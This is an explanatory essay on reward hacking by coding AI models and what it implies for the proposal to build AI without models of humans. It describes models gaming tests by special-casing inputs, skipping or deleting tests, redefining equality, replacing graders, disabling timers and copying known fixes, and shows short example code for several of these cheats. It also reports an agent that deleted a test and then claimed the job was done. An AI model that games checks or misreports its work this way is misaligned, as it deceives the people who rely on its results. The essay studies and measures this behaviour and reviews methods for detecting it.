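# Does reward hacking on coding tasks show that AI hazards can arise without a model of humans?

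## Why did some researchers want AI to have no model of humans?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Since late 2024, researchers have seen many examples in language models that write software. Developers score these models by running automatic checks on their code, and models have repeatedly passed by tampering with the checks or working around them, without solving the actual problem.

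An older proposal in AI safety is to build advanced AI that learns as little as possible about people, because a system that understands people well is also well equipped to deceive and manipulate them. Cheating on a software test doesn't seem to require that understanding. If it doesn't, some hazards would remain even in a system that knew nothing about people. How much this weakens the proposal depends on the arguments made for it.

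In a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. They argued for more practical work on systems without human models, a proposal that can be called "human-model avoidance". A human model, in this debate, is knowledge inside an AI system that lets it predict what people want, believe, approve of or do. Most safety work at the time instead involved designing systems that would learn human values from what people say, do and approve of, because those values are hard to write down.

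### The transit system and the independent audit

In their main example, a team has built an AGI and wants it to design a new city's mass transit system. The team is fairly confident, but not certain, that the system is safe, so it runs the system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, first on data from an invented city and then on more outlandish data. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. The team must now decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

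Kumar and Garrabrant think it matters a lot whether a system has learned about people. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after a limited time spent reading it. Approval is a measurable proxy for what people want, and a human model captures the proxy. Their example is a highly accurate model of the yes-or-no verdicts that people give on descriptions of outcomes. A system that searches for designs with access to such a model will find designs that people approve of. Many of these will also be good, but where approval and quality differ, the search selects for approval. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

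If the AI models humans, the team's audit becomes less informative. The team can't measure the quality of a transit system directly, so it relies on its own judgement, which is what a human model predicts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the designs the AI might produce are good, and that auditors approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the auditors, perhaps they approve 10% of its bad designs, and 90% of the approved designs are good (0.45 out of 0.50). If the AI knows what they look for, perhaps they approve 80% of its bad designs, and only about 53% of the approved designs are good (0.45 out of 0.85). In both cases, the auditors see a design they like. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the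 auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material, so that a high mark reveals less about how well the student knows the subject.

An experiment from later the same year shows the mechanism on a small scale. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers used 60,000 comparisons to train an early language model to write summaries that paid labellers would prefer. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in the reference summaries written by people. The labellers strongly preferred the copied versions to the references, apparently because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers read the summaries themselves and thought the references captured the message better.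 Copying did have some merit, since 29 of 30 copied news summaries were accurate. But an audit by the labellers would have missed the gap between what they rewarded and what the researchers wanted, because the model had learned the labellers' own preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the problem remains even when systems have no human model. When a team finds a flawed design in the sandbox, it rejects the design and debugs the system. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose flaws the team fails to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it the weaker pressure, because it acts only when the team audits and revises. When a system has a human model, its own search optimises against human judgement, and does so far more often.

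### Risks from bugs

The essay's other main argument is about ordinary programming mistakes. Even a team with a correct theory of safe AI might implement it wrongly, so it matters whether systems close to the intended design are also safe. A system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and a bug changes that dependence in unplanned ways. Kumar and Garrabrant would therefore prefer the system to know little about human preferences, since misbehaviour that draws on this knowledge seems more dangerous than other misbehaviour.

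This can happen when values are encoded wrongly. Suppose a team means to give a system a limited task but mistakenly builds one that pursues an objective without limit and with its sign reversed. If the objective encodes human preferences, the system pursues what people most dislike, whereas an objective about abstract puzzles has little direct connection to anything people care about. OpenAI met a harmless version of this problem in the same GPT-2 project. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, and also of a second term that governs how far the model drifts from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers, who were asleep during the training run, described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Without a reward signal that reflected the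 labellers' dislikes, the bug would not have led the model to produce the specific kind of text they rated lowest.

Manipulation is the risk most people associate with human models. An AI with a good psychological model of the people involved can predict what mistakes they will make and what loopholes they will overlook, which makes it easier to break into secure systems, hide activity from overseers and mislead them. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that a system with accurate models of people differs only slightly in design from one that uses those models to manipulate them. They add that if a system accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, outsiders can gain leverage over it by threatening what it values.

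Two further concerns rest on the idea that a detailed enough model of a person may share some of that person's properties. The first is mind crime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating simulated beings that can suffer. A system that models people seems more likely to create such beings by accident. The second is unexpected agents, which are parts of a system that begin to pursue goals of their own. Predicting goal-directed people might encourage this, though Kumar and Garrabrant think it adds only a little to the risk.

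### Graders, test suites and reward hacking

The AI systems that now cheat on coding tasks are about as far as possible from avoiding human models. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Language models are trained on human text from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as a stage in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns a broad base of information. People produced most of this material, and much of it is about people.

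Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In RL from human feedback, the grader reflects people's preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and code, the grader is usually a program that checks the answer. This second kind of training has produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

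Code is usually graded by a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a model can be trained on such rewards. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer's reward *r* was converted into an "advantage", (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, calculated over the group of 16. Suppose four programs pass the tests and earn 1, while twelve fail and earn 0, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the four that passed and less likely to write programs like the twelve that failed, regardless of how the four passed.

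Kumar and Garrabrant considered outer-loop pressure mild because a team audits and debugs only so often. Selection also came from outside the model when R1-Zero, the version that learned by RL alone, was trained, but it acted millions of times. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million scored attempts across mathematics, code and logic.

Passing the tests is a fairly good but imperfect proxy for working code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that test-based rewards are usually based only on the final state of the software, so they can show that a change passes the tests but not that the model used legitimate means. It might have found a leaked solution, edited the tests, or fitted its code to the few tests it could see.

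Definitions of reward hacking vary a little. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Their best-known example is a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment built around arithmetic puzzles, expresses the same idea with two rewards, R_proxy for passing the tests and R_true for solving the problem. A model has hacked when R_proxy = 1 and R_true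 = 0.

Some researchers use the term "reward hacking" only for cheating during training, when the score changes the model. Others use it for cheating at any time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses the broader sense in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), but cautions that it does not reward models for their scores on its evaluations. Cheating on an evaluation is evidence of habits that the model probably acquired in training.

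### What "a model of humans" can mean

People in this debate use "a model of humans" to mean at least three kinds of knowledge, so there is no single answer to whether such cheating depends on one.

Much of Kumar and Garrabrant's worry was that an AI system could understand human psychology well enough to predict and steer people. Such a system can anticipate which flaws an auditor will miss, or what will persuade a guard to open a door.

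A grasp of intent is more modest and means knowing what the user or designer wants from the task at hand. METR uses it to separate old cases of reward hacking from new ones. An earlier game-playing program that drove a boat in circles to collect points, instead of finishing the race, had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. Current language models can describe which behaviours their designers would object to and why, but they still reward hack. A model can grasp intent without using psychology. Knowing that a customer wants a program that sorts any list, including lists outside the test suite, does not require knowing how to deceive the customer.

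A model's representation of its grader may not include any people. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. These beliefs are about people when the grader is a panel of labellers, but when it is a script they can be about file names, expected outputs and time limits. In one chain of thought reproduced in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a model working on an impossible coding task considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. This reasoning is about software, although somebody must have written the tests.

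A model can also cheat without using any of this knowledge. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip", a narrow habit that works without any reasoning about reward. Every large language model has some knowledge of people, so the evidence has to show whether the cheating draws on it.

### Three claims and a test

Evidence from coding could bear on three separate claims. The first is that AI hazards require models of humans, so a system without them would be safe. A single clear case of a harmful failure in a system ignorant of people would refute this. The second is that models of humans make hazards worse. Testing this requires comparing how bad failures are with and without such models. The third is that models of humans make hazards harder to detect. Testing this requires measuring how often auditors miss failures, regardless of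 how severe the failures are.

Kumar and Garrabrant's claims were about severity and detection. Their argument from bugs is that the very worst outcomes become more likely when a system has learned about people, and their argument from audits is that bad work becomes harder to recognise. They did not claim that hazards need human models. At the end of the essay they listed research that would make capable systems safer without teaching them about people, including containment, measuring side effects and preventing specification gaming. They would have had no reason to include the last of these if they had expected systems without human models to be free of gaming. A year later Kumar co-wrote *Specification gaming*, whose examples of the flipped Lego block and the circling boat do not depend on knowledge of people.

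They also wrote that their arguments were "not intended to be decisive". They acknowledged that a system without human models might be hard to put to good use, and that modelling people might be the best way to achieve high performance on many tasks. The fact that reward hacking occurs on code therefore does not by itself refute the essay. Reward hacking can help show how much danger would remain if developers followed the essay's advice, and whether failures that do draw on knowledge of people are worse or harder to detect.

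Coding suits this purpose because a machine computes the score by running tests, so no person has to be persuaded. Anything that raises the score has to work on that machine, and flattery, a confident tone or a misleading camera angle does not. When people do the grading, a system can score well by misleading them. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a successful grasp because people had trouble judging depth in the video. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

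DeepSeek's developers chose such graders for a related reason. For reasoning tasks, they avoided learned reward models, which are neural networks that score answers, because they had seen that models tend to hack them during large-scale RL. For general conversation, they later added a reward model trained on preferences, but used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use risked reward hacking. Replacing a learned reward model with a program removes one target for gaming, but the program can also be gamed.

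Coding tasks still contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them, and a programming exercise with a written description and hand-picked tests carries much more. Pretraining is a larger complication, because it trains the model on human text before any of its code is tested. An automatic grader removes the incentive to please a person, but the model keeps what it learned about people from that text, including any accounts of programmers who cheat.

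## What do AI models do when they cheat on coding tasks?

Models that cheat on coding tasks mostly write code that works only on the tests, tamper with the tests or the scoring software, or copy a solution somebody has already written.

Suppose a model has to write a function, `is_leap`, that returns `True` for leap years and `False` for other years. It can see three tests, which check that the function returns `True` for 2024 and `False` for 2023 and 1900.

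### Four ways to cheat

In special-casing, the model writes code that fits the test inputs and ignores the general problem:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024
```

This function passes all three tests but is wrong about every leap year that isn't in them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) saw a more elaborate form of cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, where they gave models tests that required two different outputs for the same input. Some models wrote functions that counted their own calls and changed their output based on the count.

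A model can also leave its function broken and edit the tests. With the first line below added, the testing software skips the check for 1900:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails intermittently")
def test_century():
    assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

AI models cheat in ordinary work as well as on benchmarks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions. In one of them, an agent was supposed to update a set of tests. It deleted a test it couldn't get to pass, then reported that the job was complete.

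Changing the scoring itself takes more skill. Since tests compare a program's output with the expected one, a model can pass by changing what "equal" means. It can also replace the function that does the scoring:

```python
class Match:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True          # equal to anything

def is_leap(year):
    return Match()
```

```python
import grader
grader.evaluate = lambda program: {"succeeded": True}
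```

METR caught OpenAI's reasoning model o3 doing both in 2025. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It redefined the equality operator in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, so that any comparison between its output and the correct answer succeeded. On a programming-contest task, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program. In a third case, o3 searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so its program seemed to run almost instantly.

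The last kind of cheating is finding the answer instead of deriving it. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that people have since fixed, and the fix may still be within reach. Git, the software that most projects use to record their changes, can make this easy:

```
git log --all --oneline -- calendar.py
git cherry-pick 3f2a9c1
```

The first command lists recorded changes to a file, including any made after the point in its history where the task begins. The second copies one of those changes into the model's working version. Unlike the other three kinds, this one produces correct code. Looking things up is a normal part of programming, so whether this counts as cheating depends on what the task was supposed to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on evaluations by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or should have understood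 what the evaluator wanted.

Models differ in how they cheat. Zhong and colleagues report that on one set of impossible tasks, more than 79% of the successful cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, with editing tests, redefining equality, recording extra information and special-casing each making up more than 14% of their cheats.

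How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the task. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It eventually cheated in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Overall, cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the two sets used different supporting software.

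### How researchers detect cheating

It is often hard to tell from a passing score whether a model cheated, so Zhong and colleagues made it impossible to pass honestly. They took self-contained algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and real bugs in open-source projects from SWE-bench, then altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct count for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told models to follow the written description, and to stop and report any faulty tests. A model could pass only by disobeying, so the pass rate measures how often it cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks.

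This method can produce false positives if an altered test doesn't contradict the instructions. A language model wrote the alterations, and the researchers checked the SWE-bench ones by running both the original fix and an empty change against them. They discarded 8.8% of the tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, because either the original fix or the empty change passed. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench alterations this way because they had no standard solutions for those tasks. False positives could also come from the loosest prompt, which asked models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. A model that fits its code to the tests under that prompt is arguably obeying half of a contradictory request.

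The method's main limitation is that it only tests models when they have no honest way to pass. They may behave differently on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. The method also can't detect a model that copies the published fix, because that fix fails the altered tests.

Researchers can instead keep some tests hidden. The function that returns `True` only for 2024 would fail a hidden test for 2028. But honest mistakes can also fail hidden tests. A programmer might write `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`, forgetting that years divisible by 400 are leap years. This passes the three visible tests but fails a hidden test for 2000. *Countdown-Code* therefore counts a gap between visible and hidden test results as cheating only when a monitor confirms it. Faulty tests also make cheating harder to identify. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates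 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this type, are broken. Hidden tests also miss copied solutions, because those solutions work.

The remaining option is to look at what the model did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files as ways to detect cheating. People also reviewed the results. The judge was very good at spotting unambiguous cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

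Cheating can be hard to identify. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and also had a language model read transcripts of the runs. Both methods flagged so many runs without cheating that staff had to review the results by hand. When METR tried them on an older Claude model, both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the transcript review alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. Some cases were ambiguous. On one task, agents often tried to read answers that they wrongly assumed were stored on the machine, and METR decided to count this as cheating. Zhong and colleagues could measure how much such monitors miss because every pass on their benchmark was a cheat. Language models caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

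Estimates can therefore differ widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reviewed 1,518 runs on cybersecurity tasks one by one and found cheating in 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt. Two earlier audits in the same field found it in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits counted different things, and the models probably differed too, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any single figure.

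Some researchers plant a loophole in a task and have software record whether the model uses it, so they don't need a human or AI judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies this approach to a leading benchmark of coding and command-line tasks. The record is reliable for the planted loophole but doesn't cover others the model might find.

Models may also recognise that a task offering a shortcut is a test. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one such task stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, some low scores on cheating benchmarks partly reflect a model's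 ability to recognise a test.

### Cheating in 2026

Much of the cheating that researchers reported in 2026 involved looking up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit that the coding company Cursor published in June, Jain examined 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read the transcripts without knowing which attempts had passed, and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. In 57% of all attempts, the model had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it had searched the project's Git history.

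Jain then removed the Git history and blocked almost all internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of the original successes were copied, they accounted for about 55 points of the original score (0.63 × 87.1), but the score fell by only 14. The model could apparently have fixed many of these bugs without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. So models seem to copy sometimes even when they have an alternative.

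Difficulty still affects when models cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested eight models from Chinese developers on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui blocked the network and removed every later change from the Git history, so the models had no answer to find. Nearly all of them looked for one anyway. They typically made an honest attempt first and began searching when it stalled. They searched the project's history, then Git's raw storage, and finally the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

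The attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Gui estimated difficulty from how much a task's scores varied across repeated runs, since a task that a model sometimes solves is near the limit of its ability. No model went looking for the answer on two of the easier tasks, correcting a malformed email address and adding a file-type label. Gui's criteria are fairly lenient in some ways, since Gui counts routine browsing of the project's history and reproducing a fix from memory as honest. But Gui also flagged every model for inspecting installed packages on a task about a build failure, which Gui accepts was probably ordinary engineering.

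Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison, found nothing except that package check, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's audit of the same model makes that hard to accept, since the model's good behavior in Gui's setup evidently didn't carry over to Jain's. The two setups differed in several ways. For instance, Jain's original setup left the web and the Git history accessible, while Gui's models could read files but not change them.

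Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same inconsistency. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It also had the highest cheating rate of the seven models tested in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. It cheated in 76.1% of runs, compared with 20.8% for the lowest, Kimi K2.5. Yet when Jain blocked access to the web and Git history, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, which suggests that it had gained very little from looking up fixes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, also found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in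 another.

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the same comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

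Small differences in this ranking mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker covers more than coding tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using. *CheatBench* (2026), another broad benchmark, has ten categories of task, including coding, mathematical research and office work. It too found that cheating was common among frontier models.

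### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer, more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. By contrast, Jain found that newer Claude models gained much more from access to the web and Git history than older ones did, while GPT models showed no such increase. The gain also varied with the effort setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 gained 3.8 points at high effort and 9.1 at maximum effort.

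Rogero reports that more capable models cheated less overall on SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding projects. But Rogero also cites METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

Several things change at once as models improve, which may explain the disagreement. A more capable model can find and carry out more complicated cheats. It also gets stuck less often on a fixed set of tasks, so it has less reason to cheat on them. Making the tasks harder can make cheating more common again, and no amount of skill lets a model pass an impossible task honestly. Developers have also been trying to train models not to cheat, with varying success. A trend on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether capability itself makes cheating more likely.

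### What the differences between models show

All of these models learned from human text, but their cheating rates on Gray Swan's tests range from under 1% to over 60%. Having a model of humans therefore doesn't determine how often a system cheats. Differences in how well the models understand people may explain some of the variation, but none of these studies measured that.

Every model in Gui's experiment had the same tools and instructions, which slightly narrows the possible explanations for their behaviour. Gui recorded suspect behaviour from MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg, a video-processing project, and LLVM, a compiler project. Gui recorded only one instance from Kimi K2.7 Code, the package check that was probably innocent. Gui attributes such differences to training, and suspects that some models learned to search for answers in training environments that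 leaked them.

Comparing one model's behaviour under different conditions is more informative, since its knowledge of people stays the same. When Zhong and colleagues replaced a loose prompt with a strict one, GPT-5's cheating rate on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 92% to 1%. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero across the models they tried, but it also hurt performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks but didn't prevent models from special-casing test inputs or changing the equality operator.

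Other agents' behavior can matter just as much. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six frontier models working in teams. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

Some knowledge of human intent can still reduce cheating, because a strict prompt works only if the model understands what the prompt's author wants. The comparisons also can't show whether cheating requires a model of humans, because every system compared has one.

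## Can a program that knows nothing about people learn to cheat on tests?

Yes, any process that tries many variations and keeps the high-scoring ones can produce cheating, even if it has no knowledge of people. Engineers saw this happen on software tests years before language models could write useful code.

### How selection spreads a cheat

Suppose a system attempts a hard programming task many times, and 1% of its attempts happen to contain a hack that can pass the tests without solving the task. The hacks pass 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. After each round, training reweights each kind of attempt in proportion to how often it passes, so the ratio of hacks to honest attempts grows ninefold.

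The odds that an attempt is a hack start at 1 to 99. Since hacks pass nine times as often, each round multiplies the odds by nine:

odds after *n* rounds = (1/99) × (0.9/0.1)ⁿ

After three rounds, the odds of a hack are 729 to 99, so hacks make up about 88% of attempts. The table below assumes that every honest pass is a real solution and that no hack is.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that are hacks | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
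|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 80.4% | 1.2% |

The share of passing attempts that were real solutions fell from about 92% at the start of training to only 1.5% by the end. Someone watching only the pass rate would miss this and think training had gone very well.

The formula's terms are a starting share and two pass rates, none of which refers to a person. Hacks pass so often because people wrote faulty tests, but the system can learn to hack without any model of those people.

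If the task is easy and honest attempts also pass 90% of the time, the multiplier is 1 and hacks stay at 1%. If honest attempts pass half the time, the multiplier is 1.8 and hacks reach only 5.6% after three rounds. Selection for hacking is therefore strongest on tasks the system can rarely do honestly.

Fixing the tests reverses the process without changing how much information the system has about people. Suppose that when the share of hacks reaches 88%, the developers fix the tests so that hacks pass only 1% of the time. Each further round divides the odds of a hack by ten, and the share of hacks falls to 42%, then 7%, then 0.7%.

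A hack that starts out much rarer needs only a few more rounds to spread. One that appears in one attempt in a million would take seven rounds, instead of three, to pass 80%. But its share can't grow until it appears at least once, and a search that tries 500 programs per round would probably not find such a rare hack in its first few rounds. Knowledge of people, or of how programmers cheat, might make a difference here, because what a system knows can affect which hacks it tries.

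RL on language models uses a different update rule, but it also favours whichever kind of attempt passes more often.

### When can a score be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that it earns on average. Two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true goal, are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

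J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the example above, switching from always working honestly to always hacking raises the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the rate of real solutions from 0.1 to 0.

Leaving something out of a proxy doesn't always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy score while making the owner worse off. If it rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic (1) than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0), even though the owner gets less value (1 instead of 2).

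The robot has only eight choices of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward. But when a system can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that give every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward use different weights, a small shift in behaviour can raise one sum and lower the other.

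By this standard, almost every test suite is hackable. But Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any disagreement between the two rewards, including ones that no search is likely to reach. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but its reward counts as hackable because some possible policy would do so and leave the dishes dirty. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

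Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It uses a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The worked example meets this definition too. Before training, passing the tests correlates with solving the task at about 0.95, but the policy with the highest pass rate hacks every time and never solves the task.

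### Which kinds of Goodhart's law need a model of the evaluator?

Garrabrant, who co-wrote the essay on human models, had already studied how proxies fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), he and David Manheim described four variants of the law and called whoever chooses and acts on the measure the "regulator".

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, the highest-scoring cases tend to have both a lot of the goal and a lot of lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one.

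In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network's simulation of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs. This worked because it led the simulation into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions were wrong, so policies like this fail in the real game.

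Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For instance, a teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything more.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into several kinds, only some of which require the agent to know anything about the evaluator. In "adversarial misalignment", the agent acts knowing that the regulator will select on a particular metric. It therefore needs a model of the evaluation, but knowing the metric could be enough, without any understanding of psychology. In a "cobra effect", the regulator offers a reward and the agent collects it in an unintended way. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to claim a bounty on dead ones. A breeder would need to know that dead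 cobras earned money, but not why the bounty was offered.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as one form of it. Causal Goodhart doesn't need a second agent. So most of the ways a proxy can fail don't require a model of the evaluator.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from pushing too hard on a measure depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are rare enough, the extra pushing is merely useless, but if the distribution has a long tail, it can make results worse with respect to the goal.

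Programs much simpler than language models had interfered with their own scoring by accident before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was published in 2022. The paper describes adversarial Goodhart as a policy actively manipulating its proxy, and says that the language models it studied were not powerful enough to do this.

### Evidence from automated program repair

Automated program repair is the closest match to the coding tasks that language models now cheat on. The user supplies a buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test. The tool tries changes to the code and keeps one that makes every test pass.

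The best-known early tool, GenProg, uses genetic programming, a type of search modelled on natural selection. It randomly deletes, inserts and replaces pieces of code. Modified programs that pass more tests are likely to have more modified copies in the next generation. GenProg has no pretraining and no representation of who wrote the tests or what the program is for.

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and concluded that GenProg had correctly fixed two of the bugs.

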